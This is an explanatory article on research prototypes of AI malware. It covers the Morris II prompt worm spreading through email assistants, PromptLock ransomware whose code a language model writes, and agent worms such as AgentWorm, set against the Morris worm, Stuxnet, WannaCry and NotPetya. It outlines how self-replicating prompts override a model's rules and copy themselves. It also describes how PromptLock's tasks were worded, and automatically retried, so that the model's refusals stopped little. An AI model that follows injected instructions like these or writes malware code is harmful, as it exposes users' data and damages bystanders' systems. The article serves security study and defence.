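# Morris II, PromptLock and other research prototypes of self-spreading or autonomous AI malware

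## Worms, ransomware and what it means to control them

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Since 2024, researchers have built several malware prototypes that use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some of their tasks. They wanted to learn what such malware could do. The main cases are Morris II, a worm that spreads through AI email assistants; PromptLock, ransomware that has a language model write its code; and the network worms of 2026 that run their own language model.

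When software copies itself or works out its next step as it runs, its author may be unable to say where it will go, whom it will hurt or how to call it back. Worms without AI raised this worry about control decades ago. They spread in the real world, so their record is a good place to start.

### Terms

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine or application to the next. The standard example is WannaCry, which spread around the world in a day in 2017. Worms appeal to attackers partly for economic reasons. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that after the first infection, each further one costs the attacker almost nothing.

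Ransomware is malware that encrypts or steals files and demands payment. WannaCry was both a worm and ransomware, since it spread itself and also locked the files on the computers it reached and demanded money. Plenty of ransomware never copies itself. The payload is the harmful action that malware carries out, as distinct from how it spreads. WannaCry's payload was the encryption, and it spread using code that searched for other vulnerable computers.

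A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its output into actions, such as an email assistant that can read an inbox and send replies. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's servers. Meta cannot shut off a copy running on someone else's computer or see the requests sent to it.

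Many assistants also use retrieval, which technical papers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, other software fetches stored documents similar to the current request and gives them to the model as context. If a user asks for a reply to a question about an invoice, the software finds earlier emails about invoices. Some of those emails will have come from strangers, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, the model reads material that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. An email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's address book to an outsider. Even if the user asked only for a summary, the model may also act on that line, because it receives the request and the email as text in the same context.

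### Four worms without a language model

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how poor computer network security was. According to the appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he meant his program to spread widely without drawing attention. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the worm first checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by setting their machines to always answer yes, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

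Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. One in every seven visits to an infected computer added another copy. He had expected ordinary shutdowns, which happened every week or two and killed the worm, to keep the numbers down, but reinfection far outpaced them. He released the worm on 2 November 1988, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities soon slowed to a halt or crashed. The worm had no payload, so the damage came from its copying alone. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. According to the court, dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

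Stuxnet, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010, is close to the opposite case. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, analysed it for the security company Symantec and counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% in Iran. From the samples they collected, they traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

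Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz through contractors, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), which rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape onto the internet. Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses; it moved only between computers on the same trusted network or by USB stick. But contractors who worked at Natanz carried their infected laptops to other clients, and those clients had contractors of their own. Some links ran through remote connections that crossed continents. Stuxnet also reported the machines it infected to its operators' servers, from which Langner concludes that the operators expected the spread to bystanders and accepted it.

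Almost none of those bystanders suffered physical damage, because the payload acted only on very specific equipment. Falliere and colleagues found that the version that attacked centrifuge speeds looked for one model of Siemens industrial controller, attached to at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. It began to interfere with the drives only after collecting enough readings in a particular frequency range, which took almost thirteen days at the quickest. On an office computer in another country, the payload had nothing to act on. Owners still had to clean up the infection, and Falliere and colleagues call these extra infections collateral damage, but the harm was much milder than what the payload could do.

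That precision was expensive. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the payload on a working set of centrifuges with real uranium gas in them. The attackers also took all of this care before launch. Once Stuxnet was out, its operators could send it new code through two control servers, and infected computers on a local network could pass updates to each other. Falliere and colleagues also list an uninstall routine among its functions. But Langner points out that nothing in Stuxnet could disable the malicious code once it was on an industrial controller, so the attackers could not have called off the sabotage. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the control servers, which ended the operators' online control.

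WannaCry was ransomware that spread from one Windows computer to the next without a particular target. It used EternalBlue, attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, according to Connecticut College's *The Attack*. The outbreak began on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. England's health service was among the worst affected. At least 80 of its 236 hospital and other trusts suffered disruption, although 46 of those 80 had no infection on record. Many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The health service estimated that over 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

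The WannaCry outbreak stopped that same evening, more or less by accident. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, tells the story in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He ran a sample of WannaCry on a test machine and saw it try to contact a web domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain, as he had done with several thousand others over the previous year, because traffic to such domains helps researchers track infections. Hours later a colleague told him, wrongly, that the registration had set off the encryption. When Hutchins checked on his test machine, WannaCry encrypted the files only if he blocked its connection to the domain. The code was written to quit if the domain answered.

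People have called this a kill switch ever since, and Connecticut College describes it as a safeguard that a creator normally builds in. Hutchins doubts it was meant as one. Researchers often study malware on isolated machines that fake an answer to every web request, so a reply from a domain that does not exist suggests that the malware is being watched. He thinks the developers wanted WannaCry to quit under observation but made the mistake of using a single fixed domain, so when he registered it, every copy behaved as if it were in a laboratory. His explanation seems more likely, since a developer who wanted an off switch would be unlikely to leave the domain for anyone to register. He also warned that registering it stopped only that version. Three days after the outbreak, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample with a different domain, which the company also had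 to register.

NotPetya followed in June 2017. The White House blamed the Russian military in February 2018, called the attack part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and described it as "reckless and indiscriminate". Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage fell in Ukraine, so in one sense the attack hit its target. But the same article also reports a $300 million loss at the shipping company Maersk alone and port closures around the world. The usual estimate of total damage is more than $10 billion, a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to *WIRED* magazine (reproduced in Xanni, 2018). If both figures are right, roughly $2 billion of damage fell outside Ukraine, though this is only a rough guide because the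 two sources may not have counted the same things. Even so, NotPetya did harm on several continents, unlike Stuxnet, which reached many bystanders but did not damage their equipment.

### Four questions about control

These episodes suggest four questions to put to any self-spreading or autonomous malware, with or without a model in it:

- Who chooses the targets?
- What limits the spread?
- Can the operator steer or recall it?
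- Can a third party stop it?

Malware is discriminate if it harms its intended targets and spares others, and controllable if its operator can steer, limit or stop it after launch. Stuxnet shows that malware can be discriminate without being controllable. Its sabotage was more discriminate than that of almost any other malware, but its operators could not have called it off.

An attacker can choose targets at several points. Stuxnet's makers did so when they picked five organisations to infect first, and again when they wrote a description of the target equipment into the payload. Morris chose a network and left the rest to the worm's copying routine. With a language model, malware can inspect a machine and choose what to do there while the attack is under way. Part of the choice then depends on the model's output, which the attacker may not be able to predict.

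Some worm authors build in limits on spread. Stuxnet would not infect anything after 24 June 2012, and a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection. Morris tried to limit his worm with a ratio, but he set it wrong. Patching has been more dependable than limits set by the author. Guan and colleagues observe that every conventional worm ships with a fixed set of weaknesses to exploit, so patching that set has been enough to interrupt it. But people patch late. A fix for the flaw that both WannaCry and NotPetya used had been available for months before either struck. According to the National Audit Office, all the English health organisations that WannaCry infected were running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems.

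To steer or recall malware after launch, the operator needs a communication channel to it, which opponents can attack. Iran, for example, could block the servers that Stuxnet's operators used to send it new code. An attacker who wants malware that is hard to stop therefore has a reason to leave out the channel, but doing so means giving up control after launch.

Whether a third party can stop malware is a separate question from whether its operator can. Hutchins had no connection with WannaCry's creators, yet he halted the first version by buying a domain name. Blocking the operator's channel does not always stop malware. Stuxnet kept running on its own after August 2010, as Langner says its makers had designed it to.

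### Where the language model sits

The answers to these questions depend a good deal on what the model does in the malware, where it can have three roles.

A language model can itself be infected. The attacker's text reaches an application built on the model, the model follows the instructions in the text, and the application's tools send the text onward. Morris II spreads this way. It needs no flaw in Windows or any other operating system, and its reach depends on what the infected applications read and whom they can write to. The company that runs the application or the model is a third party with some power to intervene, because it can change what the model receives or what the application may send.

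Other malware uses a model that runs remotely. A program on the victim's machine sends requests to the model over the network and acts on the response, which may be a decision or new code. PromptLock works this way when its model runs on a computer other than the victim's. If a commercial provider runs the model, the provider can refuse the requests or close the account. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a rented server, no provider is monitoring the requests, but defenders can still block the server's address and someone can switch the server off.

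Finally, the malware can carry or install the model itself. The Toronto worm, a network worm that Guan and colleagues built, puts an open-weight model on captured machines powerful enough to run it. No outside company receives the worm's requests, so none can refuse them.

A criminal might use a chatbot only to help write ransomware, then test the program and release it. The provider could refuse to help, which may well be very valuable. But once the program is finished, it is fixed code, as WannaCry was, and the model has no more control over where it goes or what it does than any other tool the criminal used.

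## Morris II, a worm that spreads through AI email assistants

Morris II is a piece of text with no program code. AI email assistants spread it by reading it and copying it into new emails, to which they add private data from the user's mailbox. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi introduced it in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (March 2024) and named it after the 1988 Morris worm because Cornell students developed both. They later revised the paper so heavily that the two versions report different experiments.

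### How the text copies itself

The worm depends on a self-replicating prompt, an injected instruction that makes a model repeat the instruction in its own output. An infection runs like this:

1. The attacker emails Alice. Her assistant adds the email to the database it searches for context, as it does with all her mail.
2. Some days later Alice asks the assistant to answer an email from Bob. The software retrieves stored emails that resemble Bob's, and the attacker's email is among them.
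3. The model reads the hidden instructions with everything else and follows them. Its draft contains a normal reply, a copy of the instructions and private details from Alice's other emails.
4. Alice sends the draft. Bob's assistant stores it, and the next person Bob writes to may receive a copy.

The prompt has three working parts, surrounded by ordinary text. One gets the model to ignore its usual rules, one tells it to repeat the text, and one sets the payload. Retrieval compares the email's opening lines with whatever the user is writing about, and the worm does nothing until the email is selected.

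The worm can spread only through assistants that automatically store incoming messages, use retrieval when they write, and exchange messages with other copies of themselves. Cohen and colleagues thought that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace met these conditions. In both versions, though, they ran the worm only in an application they had built themselves, to avoid releasing it.

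### The March 2024 version

In early experiments, the researchers tested the text worm on Gemini Pro and ChatGPT 4.0 using just 50 emails from one author's academic account. With 5 to 10 emails of context, both models copied the prompt and leaked data whenever they received it, but the software retrieved the worm for only 5% to 10% of incoming emails. Larger contexts included the worm more often, but the models copied it less reliably. With Gemini Pro and 20 to 30 emails of context, the worm spread about once in every two to five emails received.

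This version also describes a worm hidden in a picture. The test assistant used LLaVA, an open-weight model that can read images, to sort each email into spam, reply or forward. LLaVA classed a genuine sales advertisement as spam. After the researchers very slightly altered the pixels of its picture, LLaVA classed it as an email to forward. The assistant then forwarded it immediately, without needing another email to trigger retrieval. The researchers needed LLaVA's parameters to make such a picture, but they suggest that a picture made for one model might work on another.

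LLaVA also chose who received the advertisement from a list of the user's recent correspondents, whose order the attacker did not influence. It picked people in the first three places less than 34% of the time and people in the last five more than 50% of the time.

### The revised experiment

In the revised paper, Cohen and colleagues leave images to future work and test the text worm on more emails. They used 2,000 emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after its collapse, and gave each of 20 employees a mailbox of 100. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash for most of the tests.

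How often the software retrieved the worm depended on the worm's opening text. A worm that opened with a paragraph about Enron was retrieved 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for one that opened with a friendly note of congratulation. Both figures apply when the software gives the model 70% of the mailbox, far more than a real assistant would probably use. Picking emails at random would have retrieved the worm 70% of the time, so the Enron opening did only slightly better than chance.

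The researchers then had the assistant write 3,000 emails. They counted an attack as successful if the software retrieved the worm and the model both copied it exactly and leaked at least one private item. With 20 emails of context, this happened about 20% of the time when the assistant answered an email or expanded a draft. It happened less often when the assistant wrote from a subject line alone, because the subject lines did not mention Enron.

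The researchers conclude from this that the worm would reach a new mailbox about once in every five emails. That rate is probably too high for an ordinary account. Twenty emails were a fifth of each test mailbox, but in a mailbox of 10,000 the worm would compete with far more emails for the same 20 places. However, the researchers counted only exact copies, and an imperfect copy might also spread.

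To test whether the worm's text degrades as models copy it, the researchers passed it along 50 chains of 20 employees. They put the worm into the context at every step, so the test doesn't account for the chance that retrieval misses it. Copying and leaking succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate was 40% to 80%, depending on the size of the context. In a comparison of models with 10 emails of context, the rate at hop 20 was about 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

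The worm copied itself more reliably than it stole accurate data. When the researchers had it collect only email addresses, 26% of the addresses it produced were wrong when the model had 10 emails as context, and 37% were wrong when it had 100. Often the model had made up an address to match a colleague's name it had seen.

### When the worm would grow

A worm grows only if each infected mailbox goes on to infect more than one other, on average. For Morris II, a rough estimate is:

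new infections = drafts sent × 0.2 × share of recipients who run such an assistant and get the draft unedited

If the owner of an infected mailbox sends 10 drafts, each to a different person, then 10 × 0.2 = 2, and the worm grows only if the share exceeds one half. With 100 drafts, the product is 20, and the worm grows if the share exceeds one twentieth. Low adoption may therefore only slow the worm, provided that nobody deletes the original email and the owner keeps writing to new people.

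Averages can also mislead. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security failures in AI trading systems, points out that the threshold for an outbreak falls towards zero in scale-free networks, where a few members have very many connections. Email is probably somewhat like such a network, since a recruiter or a help desk writes to far more strangers than most people do.

The worm also depends on the draft being sent unedited, because anyone who reads it will see a block of odd instructions and a list of private details. Cohen and colleagues accept that human review can stop the worm, but they consider it bad practice to rely on users to compensate for a weakness in the system. Review also doesn't help when an assistant sends replies by itself.

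*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, renames the worm RAGworm and reports a faster rate, with each infected client infecting 20 new ones within one to three days. At a success rate of 0.2, that would take 100 drafts even if every recipient used an assistant, so the newer figure must be based on heavier email use or a higher success rate. How fast the worm would spread is unsettled. The paper's abstract calls the growth "super-linear", but *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay on Schneier on Security co-written by Nassi, one of the worm's creators, calls it "sublinear".

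### Who could aim or stop it

The attacker chooses the first recipient and, according to Cohen and colleagues, has no further role. The prompt influences what the model writes but not where the email goes, which the application determines. Private data therefore goes to whoever the user is writing to, not back to the attacker. That makes Morris II a poor tool for blackmail. The researchers expect an attacker to use it to embarrass people or to spread spam and propaganda.

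An attacker can make the worm more likely to be retrieved from a particular company's mail by naming that company in the opening text, but the retrieval figures show that this targeting is crude. The worm can also spread outside the company when an employee emails a customer. Stuxnet reached outsiders too, but its payload had nothing to act on there, whereas the payload of Morris II works in any mailbox where the AI assistant retrieves it.

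Morris II spreads indiscriminately and outside the attacker's control. The text sets no limit on the number of copies, and the attacker has no channel for changing or recalling them.

A vendor that runs the assistant for all its users is much better placed to stop the worm, because a single change to the application reaches everyone at once, whereas each WannaCry victim had to install the patch. Cohen and colleagues discuss storing emails only from known senders, though this would give the assistant poorer context. It would block the attacker's first email but might do little to stop later copies, which arrive from colleagues and friends. Another option is to have a second model inspect every draft, which adds expense and delay.

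The Morris II paper proposes a guardrail called Virtual Donkey, named after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. Morris II has to copy itself into new emails to spread, so the guardrail checks each draft for text repeated from the emails the model has just read. It uses three standard measures of overlapping text, and a small classifier judges whether the overlap is suspicious. If so, the guardrail warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft. The check doesn't require another call to a language model.

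Virtual Donkey caught every worm in Enron emails that the researchers had held back from training, and it raised a false alarm on 1.5% of clean drafts. But half of the emails in their dataset carried the worm, and in real use very few would. If one draft in 1,000 were infected, the guardrail would catch it but also flag about 15 clean drafts. About 15 of every 16 alerts would then be false, and users who got used to dismissing them may well dismiss a real one.

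The guardrail performed worse on unfamiliar email. On Hillary Clinton's published emails from her time as US secretary of state, its default setting caught 93.6% of worms and raised false alarms on 12.3% of clean drafts. Tuning it to catch every worm pushed false alarms to 86.4%. These results only weakly support the paper's description of the guardrail as robust to a different email dataset. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the guardrail and designs the text to get past it.

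### How vendors and outside experts responded

Before publishing in March 2024, Cohen and colleagues reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied on 30 January 2024 and classified the findings as intended behaviour. After more emails, its AI red team, the staff who attack Google's systems to find weaknesses, asked for a meeting to discuss the impact on Gemini and ways to reduce it. The researchers accept that Morris II does not result from a bug in the companies' services.

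OpenAI told *WIRED* that the researchers seemed to have found a way to exploit prompt injection through unchecked user input, according to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*. Google did not comment publicly. The researchers also sent the revised paper to Google, OpenAI and LangChain, whose software they had used to build their test application. The paper records no reply from them.

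Outside experts saw Morris II as a new case of an old problem. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024), called it "a natural extension of prompt injection" and was pleased to see it working. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* traces the problem to the 1988 Morris worm, which also exploited an overlap between data and control. By September 2025 Schneier was blunter, writing in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that nobody can block prompt injection as a class without new basic science.

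Vendors can still make particular attacks harder. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's real assistant with instructions hidden in calendar invitations. In one case, a user who asked about upcoming meetings unknowingly streamed video over Zoom. This attack did not copy itself. Google's response was much firmer than its first reply about Morris II: it deployed dedicated mitigations, which the researchers judged could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

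### Worms on agent platforms in 2026

Email assistants can do little besides write emails. Research in 2026 moved on to agents that can also run commands and edit files. Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, consider Morris II a conceptual precursor because its model is the worm's target or environment and does not plan the attack.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, dismiss the setting of Morris II as a toy sandbox. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Morris II acts only if retrieval selects it, but AgentWorm gets the agent to write the worm's instructions into its own settings, which the agent loads every time it starts. The infected agent then passes the worm to other agents in shared chat channels.

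They ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes of infection and three payloads. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the settings, the payload ran and the agent tried to pass the worm on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The most successful route was a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, at 82%. In tests of up to five hops, chains averaged 4.8 hops with add-ons but 3.0 with direct messages, because each model reworded the text and weakened it. Some agents refused to run the payload but still spread the worm.

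One payload makes the agent fetch new instructions from a web address that the attacker controls. This lets the attacker direct the worm after releasing it, which isn't possible with Morris II, but it also gives defenders an address to block, as Stuxnet's servers did. Stopping the worm centrally is harder than with an email service, since each owner runs a separate copy of OpenClaw and chooses its settings. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the worm completely. But Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined had the critical controls switched on.

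The trials took place on one machine with a simulated chat channel, and the infected agent could try each target up to three times. Zhang and colleagues also project that the worm would infect about 95% of OpenClaw agents even if all of them used Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. They assume that each agent meets five others per cycle and that owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle. The clean-up rate affects the result more than the number of contacts does. Reducing contacts to one per cycle still gives about 85% under the same formula, while raising the clean-up rate to 50% lowers the projection to 37%.

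In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested a worm on three agent platforms, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. Starting from one message, the worm spread over three hops on each platform and also from one platform to another, with no further human action. They designed its text to keep its meaning when agents summarise or paraphrase it, so a guardrail like Virtual Donkey, which looks for repeated wording, might miss the worm.

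Zha and Wang's defence tracks text that comes from outside and stops an agent from rereading it from the agent's own stored files while the agent can still take risky actions. Once an agent has read an outside message, the defence also restricts what the agent may send or save. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules, provided the software checks every such read and treats everything derived from outside text as untrusted. In their tests, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

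However, they tried the defence on only one of the three platforms, and they tested the worm with only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report few measurements and do not say how much the defence slows an agent down. They found that ordinary work continued, but an email assistant's main job is answering outside messages. A strict rule against sending anything after reading one would block that job unless a person approved each reply.

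### Outside the laboratory

No self-replicating prompt appears to have spread outside a laboratory. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026) lists only research demonstrations of agent worms. In one of them, a single doctored image spread through a simulated population of up to a million agents. Cohen and colleagues predicted in March 2024 that worms of this kind would appear in real products, perhaps within two or three years, which means by March 2027.

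Companies already use a simpler, related technique. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts in web links that were meant to influence AI assistants for promotional purposes. In one example, a user clicks a button to summarise a page, and the link also makes the assistant remember the website as a trusted source. Microsoft does not describe these prompts as copying themselves, but like Morris II, they are meant to store an outsider's text where an assistant will read it again.

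## PromptLock, ransomware that has a language model write its code

Morris II infects AI assistants that people already use, whereas PromptLock is a separate program that runs on the victim's computer. Instead of the attack code found in ordinary ransomware, it contains prompts for a language model, which writes the code during the attack. Researchers at New York University (NYU) built it as an experiment, but the public first heard of it from a security company that did not know where it came from.

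### The discovery and the correction

The Hacker News (2025) reported that a user in the United States uploaded samples of the program to VirusTotal on 25 August 2025. VirusTotal is a Google website that runs files through many antivirus scanners, and security companies search its uploads for new threats. Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovak company ESET, found the samples the next morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025). Later that day ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock.

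The samples came from NYU. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the work, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his team had uploaded them during final testing. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* and call it by the same name.

ESET learned of the mistake two days after its announcement, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a notice from NYU's Tandon engineering school. That would be 28 August, but ESET updated its public post on 3 September and did not say when NYU had contacted it. Both dates can be right if the NYU team first contacted ESET privately.

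ESET (2025) had little to withdraw, because its press release of 27 August had already called PromptLock a proof of concept, although it also described a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate. In the September update, ESET acknowledged that the samples closely resembled NYU's prototype but maintained that they were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that ESET had taken the samples for functional ransomware made by malicious actors, which goes further than ESET's own wording. The Bitcoin address for the ransom had suggested that criminals were not responsible, because it reportedly belonged to Bitcoin's anonymous creator and the money would probably never have reached an attacker.

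Raz and colleagues state in their paper that they released no usable samples, but the upload makes this hard to accept as it stands. According to iTnews, the team had not clearly marked the files as academic work, and outside companies had copies after the upload. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program won't function outside a laboratory. That may be true of the samples on their own, since they need a model to connect to. But according to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, they call gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama, free software for running models, so someone with a suitable computer might well have got them working. The team did withhold other material, including scripts and records of the requests to the model.

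### Four phases and a loop

An attack has four phases. The program first collects details about the machine, such as its operating system, and lists the user's files. The model then picks out files that look sensitive, and the program tries to read their contents. Next, the model chooses a payload from three options: copy the files to the attacker's server, encrypt them, or destroy them. Finally, the model writes a ransom note, which can address the victim by name and list the files.

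Whenever a step needs code, the program sends the model a description of the task and the model returns a script. The program runs the script and sends the results back to the model, which checks whether the script worked. If it failed, the model gets that feedback and tries again. This loop checks only the code. The model chooses the files in one request and the payload in another, and the program acts on those choices without any review.

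Because the model writes new scripts for each run, no two runs in the experiments produced identical code. Antivirus software that looks for known malicious code therefore has less to recognise.

Raz and colleagues assumed the attacker had already put the program on the machine. They left out ways of breaking in, gaining higher privileges, surviving a restart and spreading to other machines, and did not model negotiation or payment. PromptLock is therefore not a worm, and a bad decision by the model harms only one machine, whereas NotPetya spread from company to company.

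### Tests on three machines

The team tested the program on a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each run they loaded the machine with 200 to 500 files. Ten of these were sensitive, such as tax returns on the personal computer or cloud access keys on the server. They compared gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b and ran both models on a separate machine.

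| Machine | Usual payload | Sensitive files found (20b / 120b) | Runs in which the payload succeeded (20b / 120b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Copy files out | 78% / 83% | 50% / 70% |
| Company server | Encrypt | 72% / 78% | 80% / 90% |
| Industrial controller | Destroy | 38% / 48% | 90% / 100% |

Overall, the smaller model found 63% of the planted sensitive files and the larger one 69%. Both did much worse on the controller. Raz and colleagues suggest this is because its important files are often ones the machine needs to run smoothly, such as configuration files, and they don't look private.

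Each success rate comes from only ten runs. The paper's text gives 65% for copying files out, but its table lists 50% and 70% on the personal computer, which average 60%. When a payload ran, it processed on average 90% of the files the smaller model had picked and 96% of those the larger model had picked. iTnews reported that the models correctly flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files, which seems to mix up these two measures.

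A full run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Raz and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $0.70 at the rates for GPT-5, then OpenAI's main commercial model. They did not run the attack on GPT-5, partly because commercial providers block such requests and suspend accounts. With an open-weight model, the attacker pays only for hardware. The researchers argue that such low costs would make smaller victims worth attacking. But the $0.70 doesn't cover breaking in or collecting the ransom, which may well cost far more than the code.

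### Control after launch

The researchers say the attacker gives up control at launch and the model directs the rest of the attack. But the attacker limits the model's choices in advance, because the program fixes the order of the steps and offers only three payloads. In the tests, both models picked the payload the team considered right for the type of machine, except once, when the smaller model chose two for a server.

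PromptLock can choose between files, but nothing in its design checks whose machine it is on. Stuxnet's payload, by contrast, looked for particular equipment. Raz and colleagues counted how many of the ten sensitive files the model found, but not how many harmless files it also picked. If it wrongly picked 5% of 300 ordinary files, the payload would hit 15 of them along with six or seven sensitive ones. In one run that the team recorded in detail, the model picked nine files, apparently all sensitive, but a single run is weak evidence of the usual error rate.

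The paper also assumes that the program doesn't alter system files or destabilize the machine. This doesn't fit the controller test, in which the payload destroyed files. The team's examples of sensitive files for that machine include a firmware update and safety interlock settings. Losing files like these on a real controller could stop equipment or make it dangerous.

The easiest way to stop PromptLock is to block its connection to the model, because each phase of the attack needs new answers. An attacker who runs the model's server could also call off the attack by shutting the server down, but only before the payload script arrives. In the recorded run, the encryption step came about 75 seconds in, so defenders would have to block the connection in advance. The connection would be harder to block if such malware instead found a model already running on the victim's network or stole the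 victim's keys to a commercial service, as Raz and colleagues warn it could.

The model's own refusals did much less to stop the attack. The team worded each task to look legitimate and never gave the model the whole plan. Even so, the larger model refused 68% to 86% of requests to extract the contents of sensitive files, depending on the machine. The run continued after these refusals, and the model still chose a payload and wrote the code for it. The main effect was a less personal ransom note. The larger model also refused 12% of requests to destroy files and up to 20% of requests for a note, but it always complied eventually when the program automatically retried. The smaller model never refused.

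Coding mistakes could also leave the attacker unable to control the outcome. The larger model always wrote the encryption correctly, but the smaller model's code matched the published specification in only one of the eight runs in which the payload worked. Most of the errors were simple enough that the attacker could adapt the decryption program to them. In rare cases, though, the encryption could be weak, or the files could be unrecoverable even if the attacker had been paid and wanted to restore them. Open-weight models have improved since August 2025, so such mistakes are probably less common now.

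### How serious was the alarm?

Raz and colleagues recommend monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files to expose an intruder's search, and restricting outgoing connections to language models. They also want developers to train models to recognise abuse better. They argue that defenders need new methods because PromptLock is hard to notice. In the recorded run, it encrypted only nine files and caused little unusual disk or processor activity. Raz told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus products had detected the uploaded program. However, ordinary ransomware that encrypted nine files would probably be hard to notice too, so using a language model may not make much difference.

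*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) is more sceptical. McBroom examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's protection software, and its products blocked every attempted delivery to a customer. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions. McBroom argues that AI changes how people produce malicious code but not how the code runs, so software that monitors for suspicious behaviour still catches it. Palo Alto Networks sells such software and has data mainly from its own customers' machines, but her argument is a good one for malware that encrypts thousands of files. It is weaker for an attack on nine files, because there is less activity to detect.

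SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* compares PromptLock with a real extortion campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in August 2025, that hit at least 17 organisations. Criminals used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks, choose data to steal and write ransom notes, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Unlike PromptLock, the campaign relied on a commercial service, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said in the article that attack methods had not fundamentally changed but had become much easier, faster and cheaper.

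OpenAI does not appear to have published a response to the use of its open-weight models in PromptLock. Rajora's *First AI Powered Ransomware Discovered* quotes a company statement about continuously improving safeguards but gives no source. New safeguards would not apply to copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

### Malware in real use

Attackers were using malware that calls a language model before PromptLock appeared. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using such malware against Ukraine (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2025). Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. It poses as an image generator while it requests Windows commands from an open-weight model on the hosting service Hugging Face. It runs the commands without review, then sends the attackers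 documents and information about the computer. The attackers wrote fixed requests that specify what to collect and which folders to search, so the model decides little beyond how to write the commands. Hugging Face could cut off the malware's access to the model.

The same Google report lists QUIETVAULT as another program in real use. It steals software developers' login tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for more secrets. This leaves somewhat more to the model, which has to identify what counts as a secret. Blocking unfamiliar AI services would not help much, since the victim already uses these tools for ordinary work.

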